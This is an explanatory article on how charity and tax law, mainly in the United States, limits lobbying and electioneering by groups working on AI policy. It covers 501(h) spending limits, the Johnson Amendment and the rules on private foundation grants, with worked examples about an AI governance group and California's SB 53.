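# How charity law limits the funding of AI policy advocacy in the United States, Britain, Germany and elsewhere

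## What does charitable status give, and what does it forbid?

Charity law determines which private organisations a state treats as serving the public. These organisations are usually exempt from some taxes, and their donors usually get tax relief. In most countries, these privileges come with limits on political activity. The limits matter to AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that steer the development of artificial intelligence) because donations and foundation grants fund much of the independent work in the field. A think tank that publishes papers on AI risk and a committee that helps friendly candidates into office may want the same bill to pass, but tax systems treat their money very differently.

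Advocacy is any attempt to influence public policy or opinion. Lobbying is narrower, and in US tax law it means an attempt to influence legislation. This can include attempts that mention no particular bill. Other countries define lobbying differently or not at all. Electioneering means supporting or opposing a candidate or party in an election.

### Nonprofits and charities

A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it may not give the surplus to owners or members, whether as dividends or as inflated salaries. A charity must also have a purpose that the state accepts as worthy, and it must benefit the public at large or a big enough section of it. The OECD's *The tax treatment of philanthropic entities* compares these two tests across some 40 countries. Countries most often accept welfare, education, scientific research and health care as purposes. AI safety is not one of the OECD's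 categories, so a group working on it has to qualify as scientific or educational, or under another category that is broad enough.

Canada distinguishes between nonprofits and charities. As Drache explains in *Political Activities of NGOs* (2009), a Canadian nonprofit can exist for almost any purpose except profit, and the category includes sports clubs, professional bodies and even political parties. A nonprofit pays no income tax, and tax law does not limit its political activity, but it cannot issue the receipts that donors need to claim tax relief. A registered charity can issue these receipts, but its main purpose cannot be political.

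*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), a survey written for Congress, lists about thirty kinds of tax-exempt organisation in the United States. Two matter most for AI policy. A 501(c)(3) is what Americans ordinarily call a charity. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities, and it may not take part in election campaigns at all. A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, may lobby without limit, even as its only activity, provided the lobbying serves its social-welfare purpose. It may also back candidates, as long as that is not its primary activity.

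### Exemption for the organisation, relief for the donor

American 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) organisations are both exempt from income tax, but generally only a 501(c)(3) can offer its donors a deduction. Chung observes that an organisation that could qualify as either will generally choose according to whether it needs deductible gifts or political freedom more. Some want both, so they set up one of each. *Policy Philanthropy and Its Key Role in Civil Society*, a paper from the Philanthropy Roundtable, which defends donors' freedom to fund policy work, gives the example of the American Civil Liberties Union. The ACLU is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies with non-deductible gifts, and the ACLU Foundation is a 501(c)(3) that takes deductible ones.

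The US Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1983, in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had denied 501(c)(3) status to a group that planned substantial lobbying. The Court held that Congress had declined to subsidise the group's speech but had not prevented it. The group could still lobby through a 501(c)(4) and raise tax-deductible donations for its other work through a separate charity.

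Some other countries also set different conditions for exemption and donor relief. In most countries the OECD surveyed, an organisation that meets the conditions for one also meets those for the other, but the exceptions include Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and South Africa. In South Africa, for example, donors get relief only for gifts to health care, welfare and education.

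The value of the relief can be illustrated with a married couple in the United States who have an income of $1 million and give away $100,000. They already itemise, meaning that they list their deductions one by one instead of taking the flat standard deduction.

| Recipient of the $100,000 | Amount deductible | Federal tax saved | Cost to the couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4), any year | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
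| 501(c)(3), in 2025 | $100,000 | $37,000 | $63,000 |
| 501(c)(3), in 2026 | $95,000 | $33,250 | $66,750 |

Two changes that Congress made in July 2025 explain the last row. The deduction no longer covers the first 0.5% of income that a taxpayer gives, which excludes the couple's first $5,000 (Kraschel and York, *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, 2025). It also now saves a taxpayer in the top bracket 35 cents per dollar deducted instead of 37. *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) works through the formula. These changes reduce the relief only a little. The couple could still give a charity about $151,000 for what a $100,000 gift to a lobbying group would cost them.

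Most Americans don't face a comparable choice. The Tax Foundation estimates that nearly 86% of taxpayers will take the standard deduction in 2026. The new law lets them deduct at most $1,000 in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*. But 83% of taxpayers with incomes of $5 million or more itemised in 2023, and charitable gifts made up 68% of what they deducted, according to the Congressional Research Service. The deduction is therefore the strongest incentive for people who can afford to fund a whole organisation.

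### From donor to grantee

Large gifts often go first to a private foundation or a donor-advised fund. A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) that usually gets its money from one person, family or company and is subject to stricter rules than a public charity with many supporters. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the donor later recommends grants. In both cases the donor gets the deduction when the money goes in, perhaps years before anyone decides how to spend it, so the rules also have to cover how the money is paid out.

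Charity law doesn't stop a rich person from giving their own money to a lobbying group, but they get no tax deduction for the gift. The IRS's guide for taxpayers, *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025), lists the recipients to which gifts are not deductible, including groups whose purpose is to lobby for changes in the law, civic leagues, political groups, candidates, and foreign organisations other than certain Canadian, Israeli and Mexican charities.

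The rules are stricter when a foundation or fund passes the money on. According to Chung, a private foundation that spends money on lobbying generally owes a 20% tax on the amount, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the spending in time. A manager who knowingly agreed to the spending can personally owe 5% of it, up to $10,000.

Section 4966 of the tax code taxes any grant from a donor-advised fund to an individual. It also taxes a grant to an organisation if the purpose is not charitable, or if the charity that runs the fund does not exercise "expenditure responsibility", which involves checks, a written agreement and reports. Grants to most public charities do not require expenditure responsibility, as the Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* explains. In November 2023 the Treasury proposed regulations that would define who counts as a donor-adviser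 and which payments count as distributions. The Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* (2026), updated in May, still lists them as a proposal.

Foundations and donor-advised funds can therefore give most easily to a public charity, which makes 501(c)(3) status valuable even to a group with no donors who itemise their deductions. Grants to a 501(c)(4) or a foreign institute require paperwork and restrictions on how the money is spent, and a donor-advised fund cannot make a grant to an individual researcher without triggering the tax.

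Finally, the law limits the grantee's own spending. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its status and, unless it is a church, cannot then seek recognition as a 501(c)(4), so it needs to choose between the two forms before it starts lobbying. A charity can also lose its status for any amount of campaigning for or against a candidate. It can owe a tax of 10% of the money spent on the campaigning, and a further 100% if it does not correct the violation. Two churches and the government recently asked a federal court in Texas for a decree barring the IRS from enforcing the campaign ban against those churches. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on March 31, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement*, so the ban still applies to all charities, including churches.

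The OECD's *Taxation and Philanthropy* finds that, outside the European Union, countries give little tax support to gifts that cross national borders.

### An example: one group, five activities

Imagine an AI governance group with an annual budget of $3 million, all of it from gifts and grants. It does five things:

1. It publishes technical research on AI safety.
2. It publishes a report recommending that governments license frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.
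3. It asks legislators to vote for a named AI bill.
4. It runs a public campaign for a pause in AI development.
5. It backs candidates in elections.

Exemption from income tax saves such a group very little, since it spends what it receives. Its donors can save much more through the tax deduction for their gifts. If Americans in the top bracket supplied the whole budget, the deduction would save them $1.05 million a year, ignoring the 0.5% floor.

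The technical research is the easiest of the five to defend as charitable, since it is science. Asking for votes on a named bill is clearly lobbying, and backing candidates is electioneering. The licensing report is harder to classify because it argues for a change in the law without asking anyone to vote. The pause campaign is also harder to classify because it addresses the public, and its legal status may depend on what action the leaflet calls for. Leaving out the name of a bill doesn't guarantee protection. Chung notes that in American law, articles that urge the public to react to general policy positions can count as lobbying.

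### By purpose, by share, by type

Under English law, an organisation whose main purpose is political cannot be a charity. The courts have extended the meaning of "political" from changing legislation to changing government policy or administrative decisions, in any country, as Norton and Harding explain in *Charities and politics* (2024). A charity may still campaign as a means to a charitable purpose, according to *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities (CC9)* from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. Norton and Harding note that it may even put all its resources into political activity for a time, so long as that activity is not the reason it exists. The example group could therefore not be a charity if it exists to bring about a pause, but it would have a case if it exists to advance a recognised charitable purpose and argues for a pause as one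 way of doing so. Similarly, France's highest administrative court has held that an organisation with a primarily political purpose cannot have public-benefit status, as *Political Activities of NGOs* reports.

Under a rule Congress passed in 1934, "no substantial part" of an American charity's activities may consist of trying to influence legislation. If the example group spends $300,000 on lobbying, that is 10% of its budget. But courts have also looked at how much time goes into lobbying, how continuous it is and how important it is to the organisation's purpose, so a cautious board can't be sure where the limit lies. Most charities can instead opt for a numerical spending limit. English law might allow a charity to spend a whole year working only on one bill, but this would be dangerous for an American charity under either method.

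Charity law also bans some types of activity whatever the motive or amount. The standard example is support for candidates and parties. An American charity would break the rule by spending any of the same $300,000 on candidates. *Political activity and charities*, from New Zealand's regulator, Charities Services, lists forbidden acts that cost almost nothing, such as endorsing a party on social media or inviting only one party to speak to the charity's supporters. But an English charity may pay for a stand at a party conference if that supports its charitable work, according to the Charity Commission's *Charities and political donations*.

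Under American law, lobbying generally does not include nonpartisan analysis, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, or contact with a government agency about anything other than legislation. So if the example group writes to a regulator asking for stricter rules on frontier models, an American lawyer may not consider the letter lobbying, while an English lawyer would call it political and ask whether it serves the charity's purpose.

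Few systems use only one of these methods. The American statute uses all three: a list of permitted purposes, a limit on the share of activity that can be lobbying, and a ban on election campaigning. England combines a purpose test with a ban on party politics. Much of continental Europe starts with fewer restrictions. In Germany, for example, the general law of associations does not restrict policy work, according to *Political Activities of NGOs*. The limits come from tax law and apply to organisations that want tax privileges.

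### Lobbying registers and election law

Charities are also subject to lobbying registers and election rules, which apply equally to companies and unions, whatever their tax status. Chung warns that American organisations must comply with these rules as well as the tax code. In Canada, paid lobbyists must enter a central register, and limits on campaign financing apply to all outside organisations in federal elections. OSCR, Scotland's charity regulator, refers charities planning a joint campaign to the Electoral Commission's guidance in *Charities and campaigning on political issues*, because electoral law has its own rules on joint campaigning.

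The example group would therefore have to comply with tax law and, separately, with lobbying and election law. Its talks with legislators about the AI bill could stay within the tax code's limits and still require someone to register as a lobbyist. If it were a 501(c)(4), tax law would let it back candidates as a secondary activity, but election law would still govern how it did so. A charity whose lobbying has become a substantial part of its work breaks the tax rules even if its entry in the lobbying register is complete and on time.

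## How much may a US charity lobby on AI bills?

A US charity that spends $3 million a year can normally use $300,000 of that for lobbying without penalty if it files a short form with the IRS. Without the form, its limit might be higher or lower, and it has no reliable way to find out in advance.

### "No substantial part"

The 1934 rule against substantial lobbying applies to every 501(c)(3) that has not chosen the alternative. Congress never defined "substantial", and the Senate debate left little record. According to Chung, one senator who objected to deductions for "selfish" gifts also worried that the wording would catch groups with no selfish motive. In 1930, in *Slee v. Commissioner*, a federal appeals court had considered whether a group's lobbying served its charitable purpose. The 1934 rule instead limits the amount of lobbying, so a charity can break it even if all its lobbying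 serves its charitable purpose.

The court decisions that Chung cites involve lobbying at between 5% and 20% of a group's spending, which would be $150,000 to $600,000 for the $3 million group in the previous section. The percentage alone doesn't decide a case, because courts look at more than money. For example, an unpaid director who spends most weeks lobbying at the state capitol could weaken the charity's case.

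Under this test, a single year of excessive lobbying can end a charity's tax exemption, according to WeConservePA's *Lobbying Rules and 501(c)(3) Organizations*. The charity then generally owes a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who agreed to the spending knowing it would likely end the exemption can owe another 5%. A cautious board will therefore keep lobbying well below any level that might count as excessive.

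### The 501(h) election

According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, Congress added section 501(h) to the tax code in 1976 after charities complained that the 1934 rule was vague. The section lets a public charity choose to have its lobbying judged only by how much it spends on it. The charity makes this election by filing Form 5768 at any point in the tax year, and the election covers that year and every later one until the charity revokes it. Churches and private foundations can't make the election.

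The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale. The limit depends on the charity's "exempt-purpose expenditures", which are roughly everything it spends apart from investment costs and some fundraising. A charity may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million a year. No more than a quarter of the limit can go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. For the example group, the sum is as follows:

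| Band of spending | Rate | Lobbying limit | Grassroots ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | $18,750 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Remaining $1.5 million | 5% | $75,000 | $18,750 |
| Total: $3 million | | $300,000 | $75,000 |

The group could spend the whole $300,000 on direct lobbying, meaning its own contacts with legislators.

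A charity with a $300,000 lobbying limit that spends $400,000 owes a 25% tax on the $100,000 excess, or $25,000. Chung explains that the tax applies to the total excess or the grassroots excess, whichever is larger. So if $200,000 of the spending went on grassroots lobbying, the charity exceeded its $75,000 grassroots ceiling by $125,000, and the tax rises to $31,250.

A charity has to exceed its limits by much more before it loses its status. Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, it loses its exemption for the following year if its lobbying spending over four years is more than 150% of its combined limits for those years. The same test applies separately to grassroots lobbying. With a steady budget of $3 million, the group's limits add up to $1.2 million over four years, so it keeps its status if it spends no more than $1.8 million, including no more than $450,000 on grassroots work.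 It could spend $900,000 in a year when an important AI bill was close to passing, mostly on direct lobbying, and $300,000 in each of the other three. It would owe $150,000 in tax for the busy year. A new charity has less room for this, because years before it became a 501(c)(3) don't count.

A group that exists only to get a law passed may be denied 501(c)(3) status even if it stays under the lobbying limits. Treasury regulations deny that status to "action organizations", which include groups whose main objective can be achieved only by legislation and that campaign for it instead of confining themselves to nonpartisan analysis. This rule applies even to charities that have made the 501(h) election. A group that exists to win a statutory pause in AI development could therefore fail to qualify while spending very little on lobbying. A group that exists to reduce the risks of AI, and supports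 a pause as one of several measures, is much safer.

The limit reaches its $1 million maximum at $17 million of spending, and Congress has not adjusted that maximum for inflation since 1976. A charity that spends $500,000 may use 20% of it for lobbying. The share falls to 10% for the $3 million group, just under 6% at $17 million and 2% at $50 million. A very large charity might therefore do better without the election, since even 5% of $50 million is $2.5 million, but it would have to accept the uncertainty of the older test. The election is nearly always the better choice for small and medium-sized groups, yet Chung quotes a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had made it.

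### Direct and grassroots lobbying

The election also gives a charity narrower definitions of lobbying than the older test, which can include general policy appeals. For an electing charity, a message generally counts as lobbying only if it refers to "specific legislation" and reflects a view on it. The eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, the online text of a Treasury regulation, sets out the details with dozens of worked examples.

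Specific legislation includes bills already before a legislature and concrete proposals that nobody has introduced. A charity is therefore lobbying if it asks readers in one state to press their legislators to copy another state's AI law. A slogan usually isn't specific enough. In one of the examples, a pamphlet asks the public to send legislators a coupon reading "I support a drug-free America". The pamphlet isn't lobbying, because people don't associate the phrase with any of the pending drug bills and the organisation supports no particular proposal. A coupon reading "I support a pause on AI" probably wouldn't be lobbying either, unless the group had published its own draft bill or the public had come to use the phrase for a pending one.

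Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator or a legislative employee that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A communication with any other official who may help formulate the legislation also counts, but only if its main purpose is to influence that legislation.

Grassroots lobbying is addressed to the public. It must also refer to specific legislation and reflect a view on it, and it must encourage readers to act. There are four ways of doing this:

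- telling readers to contact a legislator, or another official involved in the legislation
- giving a legislator's address, telephone number or similar details
- providing a petition, postcard or something similar for readers to send
- identifying legislators who will vote on the bill as opposed or undecided, as the reader's own representative, or as members of the committee that will consider it

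A charity may name a bill's main sponsor to identify the bill. It may also complain that "most of the Senators from the Farm Belt states" support a bad bill, because that identifies no particular senator. But referring to "the junior Senator from State Z" as a supporter is enough to make the message grassroots lobbying.

Voters count as the legislature in a referendum, so asking them to vote for an AI ballot measure is direct lobbying, and a charity may spend up to its full lobbying limit on it. Senate votes on nominees also count as legislation, so a campaign to block the confirmation of a federal agency head is lobbying.

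A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative begins negotiating it with other countries. Before then, a charity could campaign for an international AI treaty without using any of its lobbying limit, but asking Congress to pass a resolution supporting one would still be lobbying.

Because the test measures spending, the time unpaid volunteers spend going door to door with a petition doesn't count toward the limit. What the charity spends on recruiting and training them, and on printing the petitions, counts as grassroots spending. The rules are more lenient for messages to a charity's members. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a charity can tell its members its view on a bill of direct interest to them without using up any of its limit, if it doesn't directly encourage them to lobby.

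### What does not count

The most useful exception for a think tank is "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Such work may take a side, even on a pending bill, if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. In the eCFR's examples, a report that sets out the advantages and disadvantages of pesticides can conclude that legislators should act promptly, but a "fact sheet" that leaves out the contrary evidence does not qualify. The example group's report on licensing frontier models would therefore have a good case if it properly addressed the costs of licensing and the arguments against it. The report could name undecided legislators but could not tell readers to contact them. The group must also make it available to people on both sides of the issue.

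A report can lose this protection later. Suppose the group writes one mainly for a lobbying campaign, shows it to hardly anyone, and then posts it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to write to their senators. Any research costs the group paid in the six months before the mailing then count as grassroots spending. If the group first sends the report to universities and newspapers, as it would with any other study, only the costs of the mailing and the letter count. A group with a grassroots ceiling of $75,000 therefore has good reason to distribute its research this way before campaigning with it.

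Technical advice is exempt if a legislative body or committee asked for it in writing. A request from a single senator's office isn't enough, so if a charity's AI researchers reply to one with a view on a bill, that is direct lobbying unless another exception covers it. Testimony against a bill is also direct lobbying if the charity offers it to a committee on its own initiative.

A charity may also discuss broad social and economic problems with legislators and the public, even when bills on the subject are pending. A briefing for congressional staff on how AI might affect employment is not lobbying if it avoids the merits of particular proposals and doesn't urge anyone to contact legislators. Under the "self-defense" exception, a charity can lobby freely on legislation that might affect its own existence, powers, tax exemption or ability to receive deductible gifts. The exception would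 cover lobbying on a bill to abolish the deduction for gifts to think tanks, but not on a bill to regulate AI companies.

Work aimed at the executive or the courts does not count as lobbying, because neither is a legislative body. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofits and the Draft Tax Bill* notes that charities can generally argue for or against executive orders, regulations and other executive action without limit, if this serves their mission. A charity could work all year on chip export rules, government purchasing standards and lawsuits over AI without using any of its lobbying limit. It may even ask a member of Congress to write to an agency about a proposed regulation.

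Voluntary standards can also be exempt. In another of the regulation's examples, an organisation writes a safety code for electrical wiring, electricians use it widely, and several states then make it law. Writing and publishing the code is not lobbying, because the main purpose is public safety and electricians use the code independently of any legislation. Only the cost of asking legislators to adopt it counts as lobbying. A charity that develops safety tests for AI models could make the same argument if developers use them.

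### Six communications about SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. State senator Scott Wiener sponsored it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Suppose the example group had made the 501(h) election, supported the bill and sent these six messages to people who were not its members:

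| Communication | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A letter asks state senators to vote for SB 53 | Direct lobbying | It goes to legislators and takes a view on a bill |
| A newsletter article argues that SB 53 should pass and names only its sponsor | Not lobbying | It doesn't encourage readers to act |
| The same article lists undecided committee members | Grassroots lobbying | The list counts as encouragement to act |
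| A study presents both sides fairly, supports the bill and names undecided members | Not lobbying | It is nonpartisan analysis |
| An email asks subscribers to sign a petition to the Assembly for SB 53 | Grassroots lobbying | It provides a petition to legislators |
| After the bill becomes law, a letter to the Office of Emergency Services suggests how companies should report incidents | Not lobbying | It concerns an agency's work |

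If the newsletter article were as thorough and fair as the study, it could also list the undecided members. But if either the article or the study added "write to these members", it would become grassroots lobbying. A senator's subscription to the newsletter doesn't make the article direct lobbying, because she receives it as a subscriber. Mailing the article to every senator would be direct lobbying, unless it qualified as nonpartisan analysis.

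Stricter rules apply to paid advertisements just before a vote. Suppose the group had put up billboards reading "Pass SB 53" in the two weeks before a vote by the legislature or a full committee. These would not normally count as grassroots lobbying, because they don't ask anyone to contact a legislator. But if the bill was "highly publicized", the IRS would presume that they did count. The group could rebut this by showing that it regularly ran such advertisements or that the timing had nothing to do with the vote. The presumption applies to television, radio, billboards, and general-circulation newspapers and magazines, but the rule doesn't mention the internet. Many AI bills would not be highly publicized, because a significant part of the general public has to know about the bill, not only the industry it affects.

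### The ban on electioneering

The 501(h) election does not relax the absolute ban on supporting or opposing candidates. The ban is known as the Johnson Amendment because Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, added it to the 1954 tax code on the Senate floor. It covers endorsements, campaign literature and contributions of any kind, including loans. Staff may campaign in their own time, but not in the charity's publications or at its events, and the charity can't pay their expenses.

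Charities can register voters, hold debates and publish voter guides if they favour nobody. Chung notes that a guide can show bias by covering only the issues that matter to the charity, so a group that works only on AI takes a risk if its guide covers only candidates' views on AI, even if it prints every answer in full. A scorecard of legislators' votes on AI is also risky. The IRS once allowed a charity to publish the voting records of members of Congress alongside its own positions, but that charity published them after each Congress ended, in a newsletter with few subscribers, and did not target places where elections were under way.

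Issue advertising near an election can also break the ban, even if it never tells anyone how to vote. Suppose the group runs an advertisement in October of an election year criticising a congresswoman for opposing the licensing of frontier models. She is seeking re-election, and her opponent has made licensing a campaign issue. The IRS would weigh against the group that the advertisement identifies a candidate, disapproves of her position, appears close to the election and concerns an issue that divides the candidates. The group would have a stronger case if Congress was about to vote on a licensing bill, or if it had run similar advertisements for years without timing them to elections. If the advertisement names the bill, it could both use up part of the group's grassroots ceiling and break the campaign ban.

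### Enforcement after the church litigation

The IRS rarely enforces the ban on campaigning. Between the 2010 and 2017 fiscal years, it investigated 205 charities for alleged campaigning, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2008 more than thirty churches took part in an event that encouraged preaching about candidates, in the hope of provoking a court case. The IRS investigated one of them and soon dropped the matter.

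In August 2024, two churches and two religious nonprofits, including the National Religious Broadcasters, sued, arguing that the ban violated their freedom of speech and religion. The government at first defended the ban, but in 2025, under the new administration, it joined the plaintiffs in asking for a judgment that would protect the two churches. It argued that the ban, properly interpreted, doesn't cover ordinary communications connected with religious services. A Texas court dismissed the case in March 2026. It held that federal law barred it from granting this kind of relief in a tax matter, and it did not rule on the constitutional claims.

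Both sides appealed. On September 21, 2026 the Justice Department asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to reverse the dismissal, and the court had not ruled by October 1 (Brumley, 2026, *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court*). A reversal would not strike down the ban. *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB’s Johnson Amendment Case* (da Silva, 2026), written on behalf of the lead plaintiff, explains that the appeal is only about whether the judge should have dismissed the case. The government has promised new guidance on how the ban applies to religious organisations (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations*).

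An AI charity would gain little from this. The Justice Department relies on the "church autonomy" doctrine, which keeps civil courts out of religious matters, and the planned guidance is for houses of worship. Secular charities do benefit from weak enforcement for now. The tax columnist Hamill (2026) writes in *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?* that the IRS is not litigating Johnson Amendment cases. But campaigning is still a valid reason to revoke a charity's exemption, according to Nonprofit Law Blog, and a later administration could enforce the rule.

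## What may US foundations pay for?

A private foundation owes tax on the first dollar it spends on lobbying. It can't make the 501(h) election, which lets a public charity that spends $3 million a year put up to $300,000 toward lobbying untaxed. A foundation's grants to public charities can still pay for lobbying, and the foundation owes no tax on those grants if it follows two Treasury rules.

### Why the rules are stricter

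American law presumes that a 501(c)(3) is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, usually by showing that it has broad public support. Foundations face stricter rules, which according to Chung are meant to prevent abuse. Unlike a public charity, which needs many donors to keep giving, a family foundation can spend its endowment for decades without persuading anyone else to contribute.

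Congress added section 4945 to the tax code in December 1969. IRS training material traces it to problems with foundation grants, including weak control over whether recipients used the money for exempt purposes and over getting it back if they didn't. The section taxes five kinds of "taxable expenditure", which the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists:

- lobbying
- influencing a specific election, or running a voter registration drive that doesn't meet certain conditions
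- grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes, unless the foundation meets certain requirements
- grants to most organisations other than public charities, unless the foundation exercises expenditure responsibility
- spending on purposes that are not charitable, scientific, educational or otherwise exempt

At the rates given earlier, a foundation that spends $100,000 on advertisements asking people to call their senators about an AI bill owes $20,000, plus $100,000 if it doesn't correct the expenditure in time. A manager who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe $5,000, and one who refuses to agree to the correction owes 50% of the spending, capped at $20,000. According to the IRS, a manager who relied on a reasoned written legal opinion is not liable for the $5,000. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures* shows that the initial rates were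 half as high until 2006.

The $3 million charity from the previous sections would owe much less tax on the same advertisements. If it had made the 501(h) election and done no other lobbying, it would owe $6,250, which is 25% of the $25,000 it spent above its grassroots ceiling.

### What the five categories leave open

Foundations use almost the same definition of lobbying as charities that have made the election. A foundation can therefore publish a balanced study that supports an AI bill, answer a written request from a congressional committee, or press an agency for stricter rules on frontier models. It can also talk to officials about a programme that it funds, or may fund, jointly with the government. For example, a foundation and a federal agency planning a centre for testing AI models could exchange information about it without triggering the tax, provided the foundation's managers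 didn't use the talks to push for other legislation.

The IRS (2004) explained in an information letter that the limits on voter registration drives don't cover get-out-the-vote work, voter education or candidate forums. A foundation could, for example, pay for a debate on AI between all the candidates for a Senate seat, as long as the event favoured none of them. The letter gives general information and is not a binding ruling.

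A fellowship for an AI researcher is a grant to an individual. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* lists the requirements for such grants, including that the foundation award them on an objective basis. Paying the same researcher a consultant's fee to help plan or evaluate the foundation's work isn't ordinarily a grant.

A foundation may also give to a 501(c)(4), but it must exercise expenditure responsibility, and the grant agreement must forbid lobbying with the money. For example, it could pay a 501(c)(4) to study how AI affects employment. The foundation must make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that the grantee complies, but according to the IRS letter it needn't check the grantee's reports independently unless it has reason to doubt them. The grant might free some of the grantee's other money for lobbying, but section 4945 doesn't tax that.

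### General support

The simplest way for a foundation to help a charity that lobbies is to give it general support, meaning money for its work as a whole. Under *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, such a grant to a public charity is not taxable if the foundation doesn't earmark it for lobbying. This holds even if the foundation knows that the charity lobbies and the charity later spends the grant on lobbying, within its own limits. The rule applies whether or not the charity has made the 501(h) election.

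If private foundations gave the example group half of its $3 million as general support, the group could pay for its full $300,000 of lobbying from those grants.

Earmarking a grant for lobbying requires an agreement, which can be oral. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Project Grant Rule Guidance* (2024) warns that a conversation with a grantee about how to spend the money can count as one. A foundation can protect itself by stating in the grant agreement that no agreement to lobby exists. The IRS accepts this statement unless there is evidence to the contrary.

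The rules do not require a foundation to forbid a public charity from lobbying with a grant. If a foundation adds such a clause anyway, the charity has to find other money for lobbying, even though the foundation would have owed no tax without it.

A foundation can keep this protection even if the charity exceeds its lobbying limits. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation gives $200,000 to a charity that it knows has lobbied too much in some earlier years, but never by enough to lose its tax exemption. The charity then spends heavily on lobbying and loses its exemption. The foundation owes nothing, because it didn't control the charity's lobbying. The foundation would not be protected if it had made the grant after learning that the IRS was withdrawing the charity's status.

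### Project grants

Foundations can also pay for a particular charity project that includes some lobbying. The foundation must not earmark the grant for lobbying, and its total grants to the project for the year must not exceed the project's budget for other work. The foundation may rely on the charity's budget figures unless it has reason to doubt them.

For example, a charity might budget $500,000 for a project on AI safety testing, with $400,000 for testing models and publishing the results and $100,000 for lobbying for a bill that would make such tests compulsory. A single foundation can give up to $400,000. The table shows how the tax would apply to this and three other arrangements.

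| Foundation funding for the project | Taxable amount | Initial tax on the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| One foundation gives $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| One foundation gives $500,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Two foundations give $250,000 each | $0 | $0 |
| One foundation gives $400,000 and tells the charity to spend $50,000 of it on a lobbyist | $50,000 | $10,000 |

Two foundations can together pay for the whole project, including the lobbying, because the limit counts only grants from the same foundation. In its letter, the IRS considers a charity that plans to seek the rest of its money from other private foundations and mentions no other source. The IRS concludes that the foundation doesn't need to worry about this.

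The Rockefeller Foundation and *The Project Grant Rule* (2023), a guide from the Alliance for Justice, an association that advises nonprofits on advocacy, both state that a foundation can't be the only funder of such a project. Its grant can cover only the work other than lobbying, so the lobbying needs another source of money. The regulations contain little detail, according to the guide, so foundations have spent years interpreting them. The grantee can be a project without charitable status if a public charity acts as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing the money.

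A foundation owes no tax the first time a charity spends more on lobbying than it budgeted, provided the foundation had no reason to doubt the budget. Suppose the project runs for two years on the same budget, the foundation pays $400,000 each year, and the charity spends $300,000 on lobbying in the first year. The foundation owes no tax on the first payment. But if it learns of the overspending and makes the second payment anyway, and the charity again spends $300,000 on lobbying, then $200,000 of that payment is taxable and the foundation owes $40,000.

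For a grant lasting several years, the foundation may count as each year's grant either what it pays that year or an equal share of the total, according to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, but it must use the same method throughout. Having this choice helps when a charity expects to lobby mainly at the end. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation grants $300,000 to a three-year project that costs $200,000 a year. The charity plans to spend $10,000 on lobbying in the first year, $20,000 in the second and $100,000 in the third. The foundation pays $200,000 at the start, which is more than the $190,000 of non-lobbying work planned for that year. It still owes no tax, because an equal share is $100,000 a year and the non-lobbying work costs at least that much each year.

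If a charity later uses foundation-funded research in a grassroots campaign, the charity may have to count some of the research costs as lobbying. The foundation ordinarily doesn't have to, unless it made the grant mainly for lobbying or should have known that the charity was preparing the research mainly for that purpose.

### Other ways to give

A donor who wants to pay for lobbying directly has reason to look beyond a private foundation. The main options differ in what they can give to a 501(c)(4) and in what the donor can deduct:

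| Source of the money | What it may give a 501(c)(4) | What the donor may deduct |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Grants for charitable work but not lobbying, with expenditure responsibility | Gifts to the foundation, within lower limits than for a public charity |
| Public charity that makes grants | Grants that serve its charitable purpose, with money for lobbying counted toward its own limit | Gifts to the charity |
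| Donor-advised fund | Grants for a charitable purpose, with expenditure responsibility | Gifts to the fund |
| Limited liability company (LLC) | Any lawful gift, including money for lobbying | Nothing for money that goes to the 501(c)(4) |
| The donor personally | Any lawful gift, including money for lobbying | Nothing |

Unlike a private foundation, a public charity may earmark money for lobbying. Community foundations, for example, are usually public charities that raise money for a particular area. The IRS letter says they may give other charities grants specifically for lobbying, as long as they count the money toward their own lobbying limit. Chung notes that giving money to an organisation that lobbies can itself count as lobbying, so a charity that funds a 501(c)(4) should be clear about what the grant is for.

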